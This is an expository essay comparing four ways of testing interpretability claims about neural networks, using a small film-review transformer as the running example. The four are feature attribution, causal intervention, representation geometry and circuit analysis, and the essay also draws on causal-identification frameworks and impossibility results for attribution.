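# Defining interpretability by what is tested: feature attribution, causal intervention, representation geometry and circuit analysis compared

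## What it means to define interpretability by a test

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network turns an input into an output. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are learned from examples. Engineers choose the layout of the operations, but nobody writes the rules that the trained network follows. A large language model has billions of weights, and none of them are labeled. Researchers try to describe the network's rules in a form that a person can use.

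When researchers report that they have interpreted a network, they have usually done one of four things: scored the parts of an input by their contribution to the output, changed the network's internal states and observed the result, described how those states encode information, or traced the internal parts that together carry out a behaviour. A reader who wants to check the report has to know which of these the researchers did, because different findings would refute each kind of claim.

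### A film review inside a small transformer

Most current language models use a network design called the transformer. Suppose a small transformer with two layers is given the text "The plot was not dull. Verdict:" and has to predict the next word. The possible next words of interest are "positive" and "negative".

The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it looks up a vector of, say, 64 numbers in a table learned in training, and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The network then holds one vector per position, and each layer adds something to it. The vector at a given layer and position is an activation.

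In each layer, attention heads first move information between positions. At position *i*, a head computes a weight *a*(*i*, *j*) for every position *j* up to and including *i*; the weights are positive and sum to one. The head then multiplies each activation *x*(*j*) by a matrix *V*, takes the weighted sum Σ *a*(*i*, *j*) *V* *x*(*j*), and adds the result to the activation at *i*. The weights depend on the content of both positions, so a head could place most of its weight on "not" when it updates the position of "dull". A small sub-network of simple units, called neurons, then processes each position separately and adds its own result. Real transformers also rescale the vectors between steps. Heads, neurons and whole layers are all called components.

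After the last layer the network multiplies the activation at the final position by one more matrix, which yields an output score for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the total. Suppose that "positive" scores 3.1 and "negative" 1.4. The difference,

*m* = score("positive") − score("negative") = 1.7,

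is a behaviour metric, a single number that measures the behaviour under study. Because softmax exponentiates, a difference of 1.7 means that the network gives "positive" about 5.5 times the probability of "negative". The probability of "positive" would serve as a metric too, and the choice matters. A change inside the network that raises both scores by two points leaves *m* where it was, yet it can raise the probability of "positive" at the expense of every other word in the vocabulary.

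### A concept fixed by its procedure

An operational definition defines a concept by the procedure used to decide whether it applies. Mineralogists call one mineral harder than another if the first scratches the second. Metallurgists press a tip of standard shape into a metal under a standard load and measure the dent. Both groups can call what they test hardness without settling what hardness really is, as long as they report the procedure with each result. But each definition covers only what its own test measures, so someone who has only scratched a sample cannot report its indentation hardness.

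The word "interpretable" long had no test to define it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that the machine-learning literature used the word for several different ideas. Some researchers meant transparency, an understanding of how the model works, which the paper divides into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can step through its whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it converges to a unique solution. Other researchers meant explanation after the fact, such as a sentence of justification or a picture of the important pixels, which may inform a user without showing how the model works.

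A model can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Lipton accepts that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, have more algorithmic transparency than deep networks, which many people consider less interpretable in general. But nobody can simulate a linear model with a huge number of inputs, and one that uses heavily engineered inputs is not decomposable. Even a single weight can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or infancy. Lipton therefore asks anyone who claims interpretability to fix a specific definition, and anyone who offers explanations after the fact to state an objective and show evidence that the explanations meet it.

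Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sought to define interpretability operationally, by how people use explanations. They observed that much existing evaluation relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and they proposed three levels of test. In the most demanding, experts use the explanation in a real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients, and the experimenter measures whether they do it better. A less demanding test gives lay people a simplified task. In forward simulation, for example, they see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. The least demanding test involves no people and scores a formal proxy for quality, such as the number of inputs a model uses. It suits kinds of model that earlier experiments with people have already validated.

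However, an explanation can pass a test of usefulness and still be false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that colours the words of a text by their supposed importance. It highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the better-looking highlighting and so perform better at their task, although none of the highlighting describes what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's prediction. The distinction matters when a judge takes an explanation of a predicted risk of reoffending for the model's actual reasoning. The paper therefore argues that evaluations of faithfulness should not use human ratings, human-provided correct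 answers or user performance.

Tests of usefulness are still worth running for some purposes, such as deciding whether a hospital should buy a diagnostic aid. But a researcher who claims that a network detects negation needs another kind of evidence, because better diagnoses by the aid's users would not show that it does.

There is less agreement on what should replace the human judge. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rely on three assumptions: that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, that a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs only if it reasons about them similarly, and that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. The third assumption underlies the erasure test, in which the experimenter deletes the words with the highest scores and expects the decision to change. None of these assumptions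 is reliable. For example, two programs can sort a list by different algorithms and return the same result, and in "not dull" the contribution of each word depends on the other. A faithfulness result therefore means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the network loses information, so there will always be an input on which the two differ. The useful question is how faithful the explanation is for a given model, task and range of inputs.

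### Four questions about the same review

Each of the four notions of interpretability addresses a different question, so each has a different estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question if researchers could compute it without error. The transformer's output for "The plot was not dull" can serve as an example for all four.

Feature attribution shows which parts of the input mattered by scoring each input feature, here each word, for its contribution to *m*. The contribution is measured against a baseline, a reference input such as the same review with its words replaced by neutral filler. We would expect "not" to receive a large positive score. The right score for "dull" is less clear, because the word counts against the film on its own but in its favour after "not", and attribution methods divide the credit differently. Some methods use only the network's inputs and outputs,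 not its activations.

Causal intervention tests how an internal state affects the verdict by changing that state. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on "The plot was very dull", saves the activation at "dull" after the first layer, and puts it in the same place during a run on the original review. If *m* falls from 1.7 to −0.9, the state at that place carried much of the difference between the two reviews. In an ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution, for example by setting an attention head's output to zero. Either result can show that the state matters to the output on these inputs, but not what the 64 numbers encode.

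Representation geometry studies what information the activations hold and in what form. The researcher collects activations at the final position for several thousand film reviews and trains a probe, a simple readout such as a weighted sum, to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. If the probe succeeds on reviews it was not trained on, the property is decodable. The researcher then examines how the activations are arranged. Favourable reviews may all lie further along one direction, which would then be a candidate internal feature, or "not dull" may occupy a separate region from plain praise. A successful probe does not show that the model uses the property, since a probe could also recover the film's genre from the same activations even if the genre never affects the verdict.

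Circuit analysis tries to explain how the components combine to produce the behaviour. In a circuit for the review, a head in the first layer might copy information about "not" to the position of "dull", where neurons turn criticism into mild approval. A head in the second layer might then carry the result to the final position, where it raises the score of "positive". This explanation makes a claim about the connections as well as the components. To test it, the researcher can replace the contribution of every component outside the circuit with its average over many reviews and check whether the circuit alone still reproduces *m*.

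### How "mechanistic" came to cover several of them

Published work is not organized under these four headings. Much of it is labelled "mechanistic interpretability", a term for which Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four different uses. The narrower technical use requires a claim about causes inside the network. It covers causal interventions and circuits tested by intervention, but excludes descriptions of geometry that have not been tested this way. The broader technical use covers any study of a network's internals, including geometry. The other two uses are cultural. One refers to work by a particular community, many of whose members came to the subject out of concern about the risks of AI, and the other refers to all interpretability research.

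The meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" has drifted since Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, coined the term in 2020. Most interpretability work then dealt with image classifiers, and the usual method was the saliency map, a form of feature attribution that highlights pixels. Olah wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from it. His group later moved to Anthropic and to language models, where it described the aim as reverse engineering, a definition that left open which methods counted. Researchers in natural language processing, who had been probing and ablating networks for years, complained that the newcomers were rediscovering existing work. By 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe report, the mechanistic community had adopted gradient attribution as one of its tools, although the term was originally meant to exclude it. They also cite a popular 2022 guide that counted activation patching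 as mechanistic but didn't count the paper it credited with the technique as mechanistic.

Observers disagree even about how widely the label has spread. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe established language researchers as increasingly adopting it, while the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) holds that academia has not broadly done so. A reader cannot tell from the label in a paper's title whether the work involved any intervention.

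### Interpretability as a formal property of the model

Another school wants a mathematical definition in place of a family of tests. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, object that earlier definitions give an engineer no guidance on how to build an interpretable model. In theirs, a model *m* is interpretable to a user whose own reasoning is a function *h* if some translation τ between the model's terms and the user's satisfies

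τ(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(τ(*x*)) for every input *x*.

Here *m* stands for the whole model. The user can run the network on the review and translate the verdict, or translate the review into familiar terms such as "negated criticism" and reason from there. Both methods must give the same result. Interpretability is therefore relative to a user, and it comes in degrees, because the equation may hold for only some inputs.

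Checking the equation directly is infeasible because even an image of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, about 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues put this above the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated near 10⁸⁰, but 10³⁰ is still too many to check. They instead route the prediction through a small set of human concepts that keep all the information relevant to the output. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have only about a million combinations.

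*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into three conditions for a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited ability to calculate. The model's concepts must rise and fall with the user's. The output must stay the same whenever the concepts do. And the model must combine the concepts by a formula the user can follow, such as a weighted sum. Engineers can penalise violations during training, or build a condition into the architecture so that it holds on every input, including inputs unlike the training data. This guarantee is the strongest argument for the approach, because no finite set of experiments on an ordinary transformer can provide it.

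The same paper documents limits to this guarantee. In the existing concept-based models it surveys, training encourages the first condition but does not ensure it, so the link between a concept and its human meaning still depends on labelled examples. A language model restricted to 623 concepts had more than ten times the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of an ordinary model of similar size. Adding a side channel for the remaining information closed most of the gap, but the output then depends on more than the concepts, so the guarantee holds only when the channel is off.

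This school uses "interpretable" to describe a model relative to a user, whereas an operational definition uses it to describe a claim about a model relative to a procedure, so the two verdicts can differ without contradiction. Barbiero and colleagues find that probing, activation patching and circuit analysis do not secure the second or third condition, because they examine a finished model that can still use any information in its activations. This is correct, but it does not undermine a well-tested finding that one head in such a model carries the negation. Conversely, a model could meet all three conditions without revealing how it computed the concept "negated criticism" from the words.

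The formal school also provides a test, because its second condition yields a violation score. The score is 0 when the output responds only to changes that also change the concepts, and 1 when it responds only to changes that leave the concepts the same. Barbiero and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, treating its written chain of reasoning as the concepts, and the score stayed above 0.8. For Steerling-8B, a language model built around some 33,000 labelled concepts, the score fell below 0.1 once they kept the 500 or so most active concepts. This test requires a list of concepts in advance, whereas a researcher can patch an activation in a network without one.

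## Turning a question about a model into a testable claim

A researcher can patch an activation without a list of concepts, but she still has to decide what the result will be evidence for. A question such as "what does this attention head do?" doesn't specify which result would answer it. For example, a probe may detect negation in the head's output even though ablating the head doesn't change the model's verdict.

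In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (ICML 2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues ask researchers to specify three things with every claim. The first is the estimand, which here might be the average change in *m* when the researcher sets the head's output to zero. The second is the intervention class, the set of manipulations needed to estimate such an effect. The third is the equivalence class, the set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot distinguish.

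The equivalence class is the least familiar of these. Suppose two teams each train a probe on the film-review transformer's activations. Both probes recognise favourable reviews with 92% accuracy, but their weights define different directions in the space of 64 numbers. The accuracy would be the same whether the network used either direction or neither. The experiment therefore shows that a weighted sum can predict the label, but not which direction, if any, the network uses. Joshi and colleagues call an estimand identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every hypothesis in the class and a different value for other classes. Measuring it identifies the class, but not which hypothesis in the class is true. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

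### One claim on three rungs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three rungs of a ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. An earlier paper, *What's your Use Case?*, used this hierarchy to divide the goal of mechanistic interpretation into separate claims, and Joshi and colleagues apply it to each method. To apply it to the claim "the first layer represents sentiment", let *z* be the film-review transformer's activation at the final position after the first layer, and *y* the transformer's verdict.

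On the association rung, the researcher only observes. She records *z* for many reviews that people have labelled favourable or unfavourable, and checks whether knowing *z* changes the probability of the label *s*:

*p*(*s* | *z*) ≠ *p*(*s*).

A linear probe's 92% accuracy on new reviews supports the claim that sentiment is linearly decodable from the first layer, but not the claim that the layer represents or computes sentiment.

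On the intervention rung, the researcher sets the activation to a value *z*′ of her choice, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and compares

*p*(*y* | do(*z* := *z*′)) with *p*(*y*).

Conditioning on *z* = *z*′ means observing only the reviews that happen to produce this activation, whereas do(*z* := *z*′) sets the activation to *z*′ whatever the review. Suppose the researcher gives 500 favourable reviews the activation of an unfavourable one, and *m* falls by 1.5 on average. She can then say that intervening on the first layer changes the verdict on reviews like these. But intervening elsewhere in the network might have the same effect, and other kinds of review might behave differently. Replacing the whole activation also transfers any other information it contains, such as the length of the unfavourable review. She can narrow the test by replacing only the part of *z* that lies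 along the probe's direction.

On the counterfactual rung, the claim concerns a single run that has already happened. For the review *x*₀, "The plot was not dull", the network answered "positive". The researcher wants to know

*y*[*z* ← *z*′](*x*₀),

the verdict that this same run would have produced with *z*′ in place of *z*. Pearl's recipe has three steps: infer from the observed run any hidden factors that shaped it, change the variable, and recompute the outcome with those factors held fixed. The answer holds for this run only. It supports no claim about other reviews, and none about what the layer encodes in general.

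Joshi and colleagues hold that standard activation patching performs only the middle step, because the other two require a structural causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on the others. This seems too strict for a claim about vectors. A transformer's text and weights normally determine its scores, so there are no hidden factors to infer, and a second run on *x*₀ with *z*′ in place is the counterfactual run. Joshi and colleagues list as an open research question the conditions under which patching and counterfactuals coincide. Their objection is stronger for claims about human concepts. "Had the review seemed less favourable, the verdict would have changed" is true of the run only if moving from *z* to *z*′ amounts to making the review seem less favourable, and the rerun cannot establish that.

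None of the three results, then, is enough for "the first layer represents sentiment". For a claim of this kind Joshi and colleagues would want to see that the effect carries over to other kinds of text, that it is specific to one part of the activation, and ideally that the intervention combines with others in the way a causal model predicts. A researcher with a smaller budget can replace the claim with one that she can test:

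*On unseen English film reviews, a weighted sum of* z *predicts the label with at least 90% accuracy. Resetting* z *along that direction alone, to its value on an unfavourable review, lowers* m *by at least 1 on average.*

The numbers are only illustrative, but each half of the statement could turn out to be false.

Evidence from the right rung can still fit several answers. Joshi and colleagues call this an identification gap and distinguish it from a rung mismatch, such as offering a probe result as proof of a causal effect. If someone patches a set of components, changes the output and claims to have found "the mechanism", an identification gap remains because patching another set might have done the same.

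### Any interpretability task as three choices

The ladder classifies claims by the evidence they need. Comparing methods is easier if we also know what each one counts as a good explanation, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common way to describe them. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. Because they deliberately left out a standard statistical correction, they found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. Interpretability methods can likewise return plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper concludes that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and therefore state what they are estimating.

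In their account an explanation is a simpler model that stands in for the network and answers questions about it. Three choices define the task:

- *μ*, a probability distribution over the queries that the explanation has to answer. A query can be about what the network does unaided or about what it would do under an intervention.
- *E*, the class of admissible explanations, such as all weighted sums or all circuits.
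- *D*, a measure of the error between the network's answer to a query and the explanation's answer.

Let *C* be the network together with the inputs on which its behaviour is of interest, *q*(*C*) the true answer to query *q*, and *S*ₑ(*q*) the answer that explanation *e* gives. The risk of the explanation is its expected error over the queries:

*L*(*e*) = 𝔼[*D*(*q*(*C*), *S*ₑ(*q*))], with *q* drawn from *μ*.

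The best explanation is the member of *E* with the lowest risk.

An interchange intervention, for example, tests a hypothesis in the form of a small causal model, such as that the network first computes whether the review is favourable and then selects the word for its verdict. The researcher assigns the variable "favourable" to a part of the activation, copies that part from a run on one review into a run on another, and checks whether the verdict matches the small model's prediction. If a correct prediction has an error of 0 and a wrong one has an error of 1, a hypothesis that is right after 180 of 200 swaps has an estimated risk of 0.1. Researchers usually report the complement, 0.9, as the interchange-intervention accuracy.

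The other methods make the same three choices, although few papers spell them out. The table follows the mapping of Méloux and colleagues.

| Method | Queries (*μ*) | Admissible explanations (*E*) | Error measure (*D*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | What is the output for this review and for inputs close to it, relative to the baseline? | Sets of scores, one per word, whose sum approximates the output | Difference between the output and the sum |
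| Probe | What is the label, given this activation? | Weighted sums of the activation's numbers, or other simple classifiers | Classification loss, for example the share of wrong labels |
| Interchange intervention | What is the verdict after this swap? (All swaps are equally likely.) | Assignments of the hypothesis's variables to parts of the activation | 0 for a correct prediction, 1 for a wrong one |
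| Circuit | What are the output probabilities with everything outside the candidate circuit ablated? | Subsets of the components and connections | Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far these probabilities are from the full network's |

The two frameworks sometimes classify the same method differently. Joshi and colleagues class feature attribution as association throughout, while Méloux and colleagues say it answers counterfactual queries about nearby inputs. But some attribution methods replace words and run the network again, and Joshi and colleagues elsewhere count changing a prompt as an intervention. The name of a method's family is therefore a poor guide to its rung on the ladder, and readers have to check what the researchers did.

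Once the choices are explicit, we can distinguish two problems that otherwise look alike. If even the best member of *E* has a high risk, the class is wrong for this network, and searching it further will not help. If several members share the lowest risk, the task is not identifiable. Méloux and colleagues call a task identifiable when exactly one explanation minimises the risk, apart from differences that the researcher has declared irrelevant in advance. More data will narrow the error bars without removing the tie, so an honest report would give all the tied explanations.

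Ties have two main sources, which need different remedies. With probes, attributions and other predictive methods, ties mostly come from underspecification, in which a flexible class contains many explanations that fit. The researcher can respond by restricting *E*. Underspecification also affects interchange interventions. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the space of possible assignments as "essentially unconstrained" and suggests limiting it with linguistic theory. With causal methods, ties mostly come from overdetermination, in which the network has several pathways that each suffice for the behaviour, so circuits built from different pathways can pass the same test. The researcher then needs queries that better distinguish between the circuits, usually more targeted interventions. Dropping queries won't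 help if some explanation already answers all of them perfectly, because it cannot reduce the number of explanations that do.

The framework does not prevent researchers from choosing *μ*, *E* and *D* to favour a particular explanation, as Méloux and colleagues concede. It only requires them to report the choice, so that readers can treat a shortlist of three candidate circuits, for example, as an assumption.

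### The wording of published claims

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how far published claims exceed their evidence, using 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026. They rated each claim's method and wording separately on a ladder that rises from association to intervention to counterfactual. Probing counted as association, and patching and ablation as intervention. For the wording, "predicts" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. A claim had a gap if its wording was on a higher rung than its method.

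The main annotator was a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, working from a codebook and five worked examples. People defined the rungs, reviewed the reasoning in the examples and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers. Of those claims, 84% needed no correction.

Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% had a gap, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%. The gap was one rung for 41.1% of the claims and two rungs for 12.4%. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as in the rest of the papers (52.9%), so lack of space does not seem to be the cause.

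The exact share of claims with a gap depends on who classifies them and what counts as a gap. Seven language models, again including Opus 4.5, reclassified all the claims. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.66 for the methods but 0.56 for the wording, below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% across the models, and was 41.9% for Opus 4.5 when run automatically with a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues' own figure fell to 47.0% when they excused 12 claims whose gap rested only on conventional phrases.

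The size of the gap also depends heavily on how the word "encodes" is classified. The codebook puts it on the counterfactual rung, so a probe result worded this way has a gap of two. The same paper's checklist for practitioners puts "X encodes Y" on the association rung, which would make the gap zero. If the word can be read both ways even within one paper, some of the measured gap is a disagreement about vocabulary.

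Joshi and colleagues say their study measures how a reader could interpret a sentence, not what its writer meant or whether the finding is correct. The scoring ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". The models were trained on overlapping texts, so their agreement checks consistency but does not validate the labels. Joshi and colleagues also ask readers not to cite the rate as a sign that the field's findings are untrustworthy. The study does support the more modest conclusion that wording stronger than the method supports is common, and that most of it consists of intervention results described in mechanistic terms.

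Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from a measurement. Careful wording alone would not supply these. For activation patching, they name three: the patched components account for all the causal pathways, the patch does not switch on a pathway that is normally dormant, and the behaviour metric reflects the property of interest. A patching effect can be large even if any one of these assumptions fails.

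In the main audit, a single coder examined ten papers that Lin and Liu selected to cover four lines of research. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. The coder found no full test that could refute the causal claim in any of the papers, and a partial test in three. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions this requires, and three more did so in part. The two that did not do this were critiques of existing methods.

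Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and they report that none of the 30 has a dedicated section either. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, not the papers' sections, so the finding about full texts rests on the original ten. The coders also agreed on whether assumptions were disclosed for only 57% of papers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance). Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers do not state assumptions in a recognisable form, though an unclear rubric would produce the same result. They acknowledge that a small, hand-picked sample cannot show how common the omission is. The sample can still show that well-known papers from several lines of research leave readers to work out these assumptions.

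### Whether most studies need this much apparatus

All this may seem excessive to someone who wants to know why a classifier misreads "not dull". Probes and steering (pushing activations in a chosen direction) often work without anyone stating an equivalence class, and researchers who judge interpretability by its practical uses may see no reason to state one.

Méloux and colleagues reply that their formalism is a design tool. A paper doesn't have to print *μ*, *E* and *D*, but its authors should be able to name them if asked. Several of the comparisons they recommend, such as rotating the activations at random and repeating the analysis, take no more computation than one pass through the network. They also exempt exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses, and studies of what users understand. Lin and Liu likewise don't require a particular theory of causation. They ask a paper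 to state whether its claim is causal, name the strategy and assumptions behind it, stress-test at least one assumption and say how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed.

Joshi and colleagues answer the argument from practical success by saying that success on one set of inputs often does not carry over to others. Edits to a model's stored facts can revert when the user rephrases the question, and probes can fail on text unlike their training data. If the assumption is explicit, an engineer at least knows what to check before relying on the result. This is plausible, but Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet validated prospectively that their framework can predict which input changes will cause a failure.

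*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection, that causal inference needs well-defined variables but does not supply them. Researchers have to decide what counts as "sentiment" before they can estimate its effect, and the post argues that they should share this labelling process as openly as their code. Joshi and colleagues accept a version of this point. If every favourable review in the data is also enthusiastic, the same direction fits both labels equally well. They would therefore attach the label to the direction and the set of examples together, and test it again on reviews that praise a film without enthusiasm.

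## Attributing an output to parts of the input

Feature attribution scores only the parts of the input, so a researcher who uses it doesn't have to label any direction inside the network. The researcher claims that particular words contributed particular amounts to an output, relative to a baseline. Nobody can check this claim unless the researcher specifies both the output and the baseline.

To score the words of "The plot was not dull", she makes four choices. She first chooses the output to explain, here the difference *m*, and then a baseline, such as a vector of zeros in place of each word, a neutral filler word, or an average over many other reviews. Third, she chooses the method, which is the formula that produces the scores. Finally, she chooses how to aggregate the scores, because each word enters the film-review transformer as a vector of 64 numbers and gradient-based methods score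 every number separately. Summing the 64 scores preserves their sign and total. Taking the length of the score vector discards the sign, so "not" and "dull" could look equally important even if they moved the verdict in opposite directions.

### Four methods on one small function

Let *f* be the function from the input to the chosen output, *x* the input with its *d* features, and *x*′ the baseline. Gradient times input multiplies each feature by the slope of the output at *x*:

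φⱼ = *x*ⱼ · ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ (*x*).

It needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Occlusion needs no slopes. It replaces one feature with its baseline value and records the change:

φⱼ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *x*′ⱼ in place of *x*ⱼ).

Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the slope along the way:

φⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ (*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα.

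Software approximates the integral by a sum, often over about 20 steps.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. To apply them to a model, start from the baseline and switch the features to their real values one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of feature *j* is the average change in the output when *j* is switched:

φⱼ = Σ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)].

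The sum runs over every set *S* of features that excludes *j*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when the features in *S* have their real values and the others their baseline values. An exact calculation takes 2ᵈ runs of the model, or 32 for a five-word review and over a million for a 20-word one. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, therefore usually estimates the values from a sample of these sets.

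Researchers often justify integrated gradients and Shapley values by their axioms, properties that hold for every model. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output:

Σⱼ φⱼ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′).

Linearity requires that if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores. In particular, if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would have if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy both linearity and completeness, at least for reasonably smooth models. Occlusion and gradient times input satisfy linearity but not completeness.

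*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates the differences with the function *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. The table adds gradient times input and occlusion to this example.

| Method | Baseline | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | None stated | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
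| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (0, 0) | ½ | ½ | 1 |

For the function *x*₁*x*₂ at the input (1, 1), the slope with respect to each feature is the other feature's value, which is 1. Gradient times input therefore gives 1 for each feature and counts their joint effect twice. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to the input, both slopes rise steadily from 0 to 1, so averaging them gives each feature ½. On the line from (1, 0), only *x*₂ changes, so it receives all the attribution.

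The baseline is therefore part of the question, and the attributions from (0, 0) and (1, 0) are correct answers to different questions. With (0, 0), the researcher asks how two changes together raised the output from 0 to 1. With (1, 0), she asks how a change in *x*₂ alone raised it, so *x*₁ scores 0 even though setting it to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

Complete methods can also disagree when they use the same baseline. For *f* = *x*₁*x*₂² at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), Shapley values again give ½ and ½, because neither feature has any effect without the other. Integrated gradients gives ⅓ and ⅔, because the output responds more steeply to *x*₂ along the line from the baseline to the input. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such disagreement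 is evidence about the model only if the methods share their baseline and other settings.

The film review shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose *m* is 1.7 for the full text, −2.1 with a filler in place of "not", −0.3 with a filler in place of "dull", and 0.2 with fillers in place of both. Occlusion gives "not" a score of 3.8 and "dull" a score of 2.0. With these two words as the only features, the Shapley value of "not" is 1.65 and that of "dull" is −0.15. The word "dull" lowers *m* by 2.3 without "not" and raises it by 2.0 with "not". The Shapley value averages these two effects, so it is close to zero, and someone who saw only the Shapley values might conclude that "dull" hardly matters.

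### What it means for a word to be absent

A vector of zeros may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output on it may not reflect its normal behaviour. Replacing the removed words with words from other reviews gives more ordinary inputs but can still produce combinations that never occur. Another version of Shapley values avoids this by averaging the output only over inputs consistent with the features kept.

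The two versions differ when features are correlated. For example, suppose a model outputs *x*₁ and ignores *x*₂, on data where both features are 0 in half the examples and both are 1 in the other half. At (1, 1), the replacement version gives scores of ½ and 0. The conditional version gives ¼ and ¼, because knowing *x*₂ is enough to predict the output. A researcher who wants to know which features the model uses needs the replacement version, even though it tests the model on unnatural inputs.

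Engineers can also train a baseline into the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does this with Steerling-8B, a concept-based language model that learns to reconstruct text in which a special marker replaces randomly chosen words. This training gives the marker an advantage over zeros, which ordinary language models aren't trained to handle. But the marker stands for an unknown word, so it gives a comparison with some other word rather than with no word at all, and researchers must still decide whether they want that comparison.

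### What the scores cannot reveal about nearby inputs

People often use attributions to predict what the model would do if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a clinical trials study that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival outcome. The paper shows that such inferences can fail for every complete and linear attribution method.

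Two models with a single input are enough to see why:

*f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*².

The models *f* and *g* both output 0 at the baseline *x* = 0 and 1 at the input *x* = 1, so every attribution method that satisfies completeness gives *x* a score of 1 in both. But the slope at *x* = 1 is +1 for *f* and −1 for *g*, so a small increase in *x* raises the output of *f* and lowers the output of *g*. A user cannot tell from the score alone which model she has.

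Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens very generally, provided the input can vary continuously around *x* and some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour under study inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

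The proof constructs a model with any chosen local behaviour, such as an output that falls as the feature rises, and any chosen attribution score. The model follows the chosen behaviour near the input and continues as a straight line outside that neighbourhood. Changing the line's slope changes the average output over the baseline, and completeness ties the score to that average, so the right slope produces the chosen score. A model whose output rises with the feature near the input can therefore have the same score as one whose output falls.

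The phrase "no better than random guessing" has a precise meaning here. Imagine a user who has to decide from the scores alone whether a model is insensitive to a feature (the null hypothesis) or sensitive to it. Her specificity is the probability that she accepts the null hypothesis when it is true, and her sensitivity the probability that she rejects it when the alternative is true, each taken for the worst model of its kind. The theorem states that

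specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip achieves 0.5 and 0.5, and always rejecting achieves 0 and 1. In the worst case, no rule based on the scores can beat that trade-off. The scores for a particular trained network may still be informative, but the user cannot rely on them without knowing more about the model.

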